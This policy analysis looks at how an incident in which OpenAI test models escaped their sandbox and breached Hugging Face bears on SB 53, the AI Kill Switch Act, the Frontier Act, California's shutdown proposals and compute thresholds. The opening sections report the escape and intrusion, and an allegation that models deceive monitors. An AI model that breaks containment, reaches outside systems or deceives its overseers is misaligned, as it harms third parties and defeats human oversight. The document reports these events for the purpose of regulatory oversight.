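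An unreleased OpenAI research model carried out most of the breach, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part. The agents downloaded private code from Hugging Face. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its own customers' data (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Test models have reached the internet, and an OpenAI team notices |
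| 11–13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report |

The May entry comes from Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. They quote OpenAI as admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and report that the models in the test lacked the automatic systems that normally review and block risky activity.

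*An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) concludes that the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois and New York would not have required OpenAI to report the incident to a regulator. According to KQED, OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

The EU's rules probably required OpenAI to file a report. The company signed the code of practice, which gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a covered model. Counting from 19 July, the deadline was 24 July. How the rules apply to an unreleased model is somewhat unclear, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. The AI Office could not yet have fined OpenAI for a missed report, because its power to issue fines began nine days after the deadline.

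### Whether the 10^26 threshold left the incident outside SB 53

According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the incident outside the rules. The threshold may be one obstacle, but the statute contains others that would have remained at any threshold.

SB 53 requires a report only if the event is a "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model, meaning one above 10^26 operations. The act recognizes four kinds of incident:

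- someone gains access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.

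Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the Hugging Face attack, and the known damage was far below the $1 billion in the act's definition of catastrophic risk. These facts rule out the first three. KQED treats the fourth as ruled out too, because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The exclusion may not have applied, because it covers an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. A regulator could have argued that escaping the sandbox was a different behavior from the one under test. The regulator would still have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that this revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Bonta's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's models try to deceive monitors about their misbehavior. If he can prove this about the July incident, the argument for a report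 becomes much stronger. However, the state said that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold.

OpenAI describes the unreleased model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the training compute of both remains unknown. If both were trained with less than 10^26 operations, McCandlish is right that the act could not have covered the incident, however much harm it caused. Even if one was above that threshold, the act did not require a report under the state's interpretation. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would therefore not have been enough to require a report unless California also changed what counts as an incident.

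A shorter deadline alone would not have helped either, since OpenAI made the attack public two days after detecting it. It matters more whether the law covers escapes that haven't yet hurt anyone. If SB 53 had required developers to report any escape from a test environment, the 15-day deadline for reporting the May escape would have fallen on 10 June, a month before the attack began. With a 48-hour deadline, the state would have known by 28 May, 13 days earlier.

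Such a duty would produce more reports, many of them about minor failures, and the state would need staff who could tell which ones mattered. But a developer must already investigate an escape to fix it, so writing a short report adds little work.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). This is a true control requirement, like those in the building directive.

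The Department of Homeland Security could also order a slowdown or shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Fines would reach $2 million a day for violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Developers would have 15 days to report a covered incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

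The bill replaces the count of operations with two tests based on dollar amounts. Training must have cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and a company offering the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

Both tests could weaken the bill, the revenue test more than the cost test. Like the cost test New York dropped from the RAISE Act, the bill's cost test would cover fewer models as computing gets cheaper. Read literally, the revenue test would exempt a model released in February 2027 until 2028, because the model earned nothing in 2026. Developers often replace their best models within a year, so a model could be replaced before the bill covers it. The bill would work better if "system" meant a product such as ChatGPT, whatever model it runs on.

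The bill might also not cover the incident that inspired it. Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that covered systems are those offered to third parties. The July attack began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model. Legislators have reason to exclude tests because developers should be free to provoke bad behavior under controlled conditions. They could keep that freedom and still cover the incident by ending the exclusion once a model leaves the test environment.

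Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, so the government needs clear authority to stop a system that causes catastrophic harm. Several AI safety groups, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, support the bill (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*). Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, argues more broadly for enforceable standards, because the companies that now decide how to test and contain dangerous models also have the strongest commercial reasons to hurry.

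Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation, doubts the government could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also told Reason he fears that companies would do only the required minimum and stop competing on safety (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026).

The July timeline supports his first objection. The agents did much of their work within 13 hours, and OpenAI noticed six days after the intrusion ended. No official could have ordered a shutdown in time. Monitoring has to come first, because a kill switch is of little use to a company that doesn't know its model has escaped. The ability to shut a model down is still valuable when an attack lasts longer, or when a company knows about a danger and refuses to act.

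Thierer's second objection is weaker, because competition hasn't clearly raised standards. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels. A legal minimum might discourage some companies from exceeding it, but it would also limit how far they could lower their standards.

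The daily fine deters smaller companies more than the largest ones. A system that earns $500 million a year brings in about $1.4 million a day, far less than the $20 million fine. But a system that earns more than $7.3 billion a year brings in more each day than the fine. Its owner might profit from defying the order while fighting it in court, although few companies would want to do that publicly.

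At the end of November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If it fails, it has better prospects in the next Congress, because Democrats will control the House and Lieu will be their fourth-ranking member there.

### The Frontier Act

The Frontier Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, relies more on inspection. It would require audits and assessments based on a developer's revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could license independent organizations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal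 penalties.

Its suspension power would probably not have applied in July, since the attack fell far short of a catastrophe. Audits might have helped more, because an auditor who visited OpenAI between late May and early July could have asked which internal tests ran without automatic monitoring and whether any model had already reached the internet.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, calls the bill essentially a federal version of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and a real attempt. He criticizes it for giving enforcement to a single official, because the law could go unenforced if that official isn't interested. The bill also doesn't require developers to keep catastrophic risk below a set level, and its full licensing system applies only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending.

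Mowshowitz's concern about enforcement is more serious because the bill would override state laws. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. If the federal official did nothing, California and New York could not step in. A single national standard would spare developers the inconvenience of following different state rules, such as deadlines of 15 days in one state and 72 hours in another, but that inconvenience is small because a company can meet both deadlines by using the shorter one.

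Trahan proposed a compromise on 19 November. According to her summary, states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does, and the federal law would override only weaker ones. She had not published new bill text by 26 November. Lieu says he would reject a bill that bars states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones, and he is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

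Open-weight models are a problem for both bills because a developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Mowshowitz argues that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and prevent catastrophic harm. A control requirement for these models has to take effect before release, while the developer still has the only copy.

### California's proposed shutdown power

California may act before Congress does. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that would let state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Developers would also have to show that they can shut down their models, and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

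To issue an order, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This test is broader than the Frontier Act's because it includes loss of control, and officials might have been able to use it in July without waiting for deaths or $1 billion in damage.

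Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations also call for independent testing while companies train, develop and deploy their models. Licensed auditors would give the state their unredacted findings. The expert panel suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself, because a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. French building owners have the same advantage over the inspectors they commission.

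The proposals are not binding. California's legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" into law. In a statement to Jefferson Public Radio, Anthropic welcomed the report's support for independent evaluation but did not endorse the shutdown power.

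## How AI thresholds are revised: the dispute over 10^26 and 10^25 operations

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and California's of 10^26 have not changed since lawmakers adopted them, but both were disputed in 2026. In June, Anthropic, which had supported 10^26 in California, began recommending 10^25 for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, says 10^25 is far below the frontier and would burden small companies. A bill in the House of Representatives would let a regulator raise the threshold but not lower it.

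### Who can change the number

The European Commission can amend the EU threshold by delegated act, a rule it adopts itself under powers in the original law. Parliament or the Council can block the act, normally within three months. Article 51 of the AI Act calls for an amendment when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Kumar and Manning (2025) point out in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the threshold can be raised or lowered.

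California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to SB 53's definitions, but the legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Both considerations favor training compute over capability scores.

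Passing a new statute can be quick or very slow. New York's legislature rewrote the RAISE Act's developer test before the act took effect but kept the 10^26 level. In Congress, 11 AI bills cleared a House committee in July 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set the initial compute threshold at 10^26 operations. It would let the under secretary of commerce for AI security "increase" the compute and size thresholds by regulation, so Congress would not have to vote on each change. The under secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years, and an increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

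| Law or bill | Who can change the compute level | Direction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | up or down | still 10^25 |
| California SB 53 | legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | up or down | first advice due by 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | government, by presidential decree | up or down | still 10^26 |
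| Frontier Act, July text | under secretary of commerce | up only | not enacted |

The July text requires the under secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when setting the level. Such advances are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the under secretary could not lower it.

California might still be able to set a lower threshold than Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills in Congress in early December, including a revised Frontier Act, and reports that none of them would override stronger state laws.

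### Growing compute brings more models over the threshold

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed each threshold if developers keep using more compute. They combined two estimates of growth and projected that the total compute used for AI would rise about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among large and small models in the same proportions as between 2017 and 2023, when most training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest.

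| Models above | April 2025 | End of 2028, median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

They expect the number of models added each year to grow. The totals are not forecasts of how many models the EU will regulate, because some models will be available only outside the EU. Companies that modify existing models could raise the regulated number.

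Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had made a similar prediction about the EU in 2024. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, he estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $104 million and one of 10^25 about $10 million. Both figures included an extra 50% for bugs and failed attempts. Few companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but many had spent $10 million. He concluded that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected.

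Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations, which makes the forecast for 10^26 look too high. The effect on the forecast for 10^25 is less clear. A developer with 10^27 operations available can do five training runs of 2 × 10^26 or twenty of 5 × 10^25, so smaller runs could put more models between the two thresholds. There could also be fewer than expected if developers use the operations they save for experiments.

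A longer list of models is hard for a small regulator to handle, but it doesn't prove that the threshold is too low. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations in 2028 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2024. If the earlier model deserved scrutiny because of what it could do, so does the later one, however many similar models exist. The case for raising the threshold is stronger if the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models, as the EU's definition of systemic risk suggests.

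### Better methods let capable models stay below it

Suppose a certain ability requires *C*₀ operations today, and better training methods divide the requirement by *a* every year. After *t* years it requires

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *a*^*t*

The difficulty is in estimating *a*. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, suggests that better algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress, with larger training runs and more spending on data making up the rest. To turn this share into a yearly rate, one also needs to know how fast the rest is growing. If the rest is equivalent to doubling compute every year, a 60% share means

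*a* = 2^(0.6/0.4) ≈ 2.8

If it is equivalent to quadrupling compute, *a* is 4^1.5, or 8. The table shows how each rate would change the number of operations needed for an ability that initially requires 10^26.

| Years later | Operations needed if *a* = 2.8 | Operations needed if *a* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^23 |

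The compute needed for the ability falls below the EU's threshold after about 27 months at the slower rate and 13 months at the faster one. Lowering California's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would make up for one to two years of progress in training methods, after which the state would face the same problem. These rates are rough, and an 80% share would imply a factor of 16 even if compute only doubled.

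Raising a fixed threshold reduces the number of models covered but leaves out more of the dangerous ones. The dispute over 10^25 is largely about whether it is worse to cover too many models or to miss dangerous ones.

### A threshold relative to the largest training run

Kumar and Manning also study a threshold that rises as training runs grow. It covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the operations used in the largest run so far. If the largest run used 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 3 × 10^25. They forecast that a median of 14 to 16 new models a year would meet this threshold from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35.

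Some simple arithmetic explains why the number stays steady. Let *T* be the compute spent on training all models in a year, and suppose the largest run uses a fifth of it. If models within a factor of ten of the largest use 90% of *T*, and their average size is 30% of the largest, their number is

0.9*T* / (0.3 × 0.2*T*) = 15

*T* cancels out, so total compute can grow a hundredfold without lengthening the list. A regulator could plan its staffing years ahead.

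The drawback is that a dangerous model stops being covered once developers train larger ones. In the example, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the threshold of 3 × 10^25. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, the threshold passes 5 × 10^25 in less than five months. The model could still help someone make a biological weapon, and any better tools built for it since then might make it more useful for that.

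In some fields, an older model becomes less dangerous as newer ones appear. In cybersecurity, for example, companies can use a stronger model to find and fix the flaws that a weaker one would exploit. The argument is weaker for biology, because vaccines and protective equipment take much longer to produce than a software patch.

A law could keep covering any model that had once been above the threshold, but this would solve the problem only for old models. An equally dangerous model trained a year later with 5 × 10^25 operations would never have been above the threshold. Better training methods make this more likely, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of danger while the relative threshold rises.

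Applying the rule would also require knowing the size of the largest training run in order to calculate a tenth of it, and developers usually keep that number secret. A single company could also raise the threshold for all its competitors by training one enormous model, even if that model performed poorly.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would avoid much of this dispute by regulating large AI developers instead of particular models. They argue that updating criteria such as training compute may be difficult even for an agency with the power to do so. A company's spending is easier to establish than its models' capabilities, and a law based on spending would still cover an efficient company that trained only small models. It would miss a small company with a dangerous model, a gap that grows more serious as training gets cheaper.

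### Anthropic's move from 10^26 to 10^25

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said the bill could be a solid starting point for national rules, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. Co-founder Sam McCandlish now says the company also saw the 10^26 threshold as a starting point, IT之家 reports.

The company's June 2026 framework, Anthropic (2026), combines a lower compute threshold with a test of size. It would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and also has either

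- more than $500 million a year in revenue derived from AI, adjusted for inflation, or
- more than $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development.

Anthropic expected the criteria to change mainly because dangerous models may take less compute to train over time. It recommended that an agency review the criteria at least once a year. McCandlish added in December that a threshold of 10^26 operations alone could miss some highly capable models, and that regulators should also look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

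A developer can meet the size test through either spending or revenue, so a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing would be covered because of its spending. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the Frontier Act, points out that an earlier draft of the bill used revenue alone, so such a laboratory would have had no duties. The July text mostly fixes this by requiring any developer above 10^26 operations to publish reports and disclose incidents. But its definition of a large developer requires both $1 billion in AI spending and $50 million in revenue over three years, so a laboratory without sales would avoid the annual audit.

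Anthropic then turned its framework into a draft federal bill, which Politico made public on 16 October. The government would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* includes a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, that developers would also have to report a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

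The draft appears weaker than the framework on revision. According to Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of LawAI describes the draft's provisions for agency rulemaking as "almost nonexistent" and those in the Frontier Act as very strong. If that means an agency could not revise the coverage criteria, the 10^25 threshold would stay in place until Congress voted again, and on the estimates above it could be badly outdated within two years.

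Bullock offers a possible defense, that an administration hostile to a particular AI company could abuse flexible powers. Anthropic has some reason to worry about this, since CNA reports that the federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. But a power to adjust a compute threshold is much less open to abuse than a power to halt a model, because it is hard to aim at one company, provided the new level applies to every developer and takes effect only after several months' notice.

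### Sacks's objection

Sacks responded the day after the draft became public. He accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. The costs would therefore fall on smaller developers, which can't absorb them as easily as the largest laboratories can, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

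His figure for the frontier may be right for the largest models, but it describes the frontier as a whole poorly. In 2026, Anthropic models advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is less than ten times the 10^25 threshold.

Whether the rules would cover startups depends on the size tests. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the rules should apply only to companies above one of the two dollar amounts. Five hypothetical developers that earn all their revenue from AI illustrate the effect.

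| Developer | Largest training run | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research spending | SB 53 | 10^25 alone | 10^25 with size tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software startup | 2 × 10^25 | $60 million | $80 million | not covered | covered | not covered |
| Growing laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | $100 million | $400 million | frontier developer | covered | not covered |
| Laboratory with no product | 3 × 10^26 | none | $1.5 billion | frontier developer | covered | covered |
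| Established software company | 1.2 × 10^25 | $700 million | $200 million | not covered | covered | covered |
| Efficient laboratory | 8 × 10^25 | $5 billion | $4 billion | not covered | covered | covered |

Sacks's objection is a good one against a threshold of 10^25 operations alone, which would cover the software startup. The size tests exempt the startup. If its revenue doubled every year, it would pass $500 million after about three years, and by then it could hire people to handle the reports. Sacks may mean this by "eventually", but the drafters intended the rule to start applying when a company becomes large.

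His argument is stronger for the established software company. At Clark's 2024 prices, its training run cost about $12 million, less than 2% of its revenue, and its model is probably far from the frontier. If compliance cost $5 million a year, the company would pay 0.7% of its revenue and the efficient laboratory would pay 0.1%. As computing gets cheaper, more companies like this will train a model above 10^25 operations as a sideline. An annual review could exempt them after an evaluation found their models harmless.

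It is less certain that the bill itself contains the size tests, and if it doesn't, Sacks is right about the startups. A summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), attributes the tests to the June framework and doesn't list them among the bill's provisions. But Anthropic told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, which suggests that it includes them.

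The table also shows a weakness that Sacks didn't raise. The growing laboratory must publish reports and disclose incidents under SB 53, but it would have no duties under Anthropic's criteria, even though its largest model used twenty times the threshold amount of compute. According to Baker Botts, the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting, so a law with a lower compute threshold could remove existing duties from a developer with a very large model. Legislators could prevent that by keeping basic reporting duties for every developer with a model above 10^26 operations and applying the size tests only between 10^25 and 10^26.

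### What a schedule fixed in advance would need

None of the proposals follows the example of the EU's building directive, which set, more than five years in advance, the date for lowering its threshold from 290 to 70 kilowatts. The political advantage of such a schedule is that the threshold would fall unless somebody acted to stop it, whereas under SB 53 it stays at 10^26 if the legislature does nothing.

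The main obstacle is the rate of change. If training methods improve by a factor of 2.8 a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls about 180-fold in five years. Small errors in the rate also compound. Suppose a legislature assumed a factor of 2.8 and lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 4.4 × 10^24 over three years. The final threshold would be more than 20 times too high to cover the models it was meant for if the true rate were 8, and almost seven times too low if it were 1.5.

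A workable schedule would therefore have to fix the dates and a formula in advance, with the numbers calculated from measurements. Each year, a testing agency could identify the model that used the least training compute to gain an ability legislators worry about, such as finding and exploiting serious software flaws without help. The next threshold could be half that model's training compute. This resembles the inflation adjustment that the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman wants for bank thresholds, except that the number would usually go down.

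To judge whether the current threshold is too high, the agency would need compute figures and test access for models below it. Many more developers would then have a light reporting duty, perhaps covering only the training compute of their largest model. Public information is not enough. Anthropic recommended 10^25 in June but didn't disclose until December that most of its models were below 10^26, so for almost six months legislators had to judge the proposal without the best evidence for it.

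Frequent reviews matter as much as the formula. Under the Frontier Act's two-year interval, efficiency could improve 8-fold at the slower rate and 64-fold at the faster one between required reviews. Even with yearly reviews, 180 days' notice would leave a new threshold 1.7 to 2.8 times too high on the day it took effect. Developers need some notice because they plan large training runs months ahead, but the agency could allow for the delay by setting the threshold lower at the start.

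Finally, the law would have to deal with existing models. A building owner can install controls in an old building, but a developer can't reduce the compute it has already used. If the threshold fell from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25, a two-year-old model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be above it. Its developer could still test the model, report incidents and, unless it had published the weights, restrict access, so those duties could begin after a short transition.
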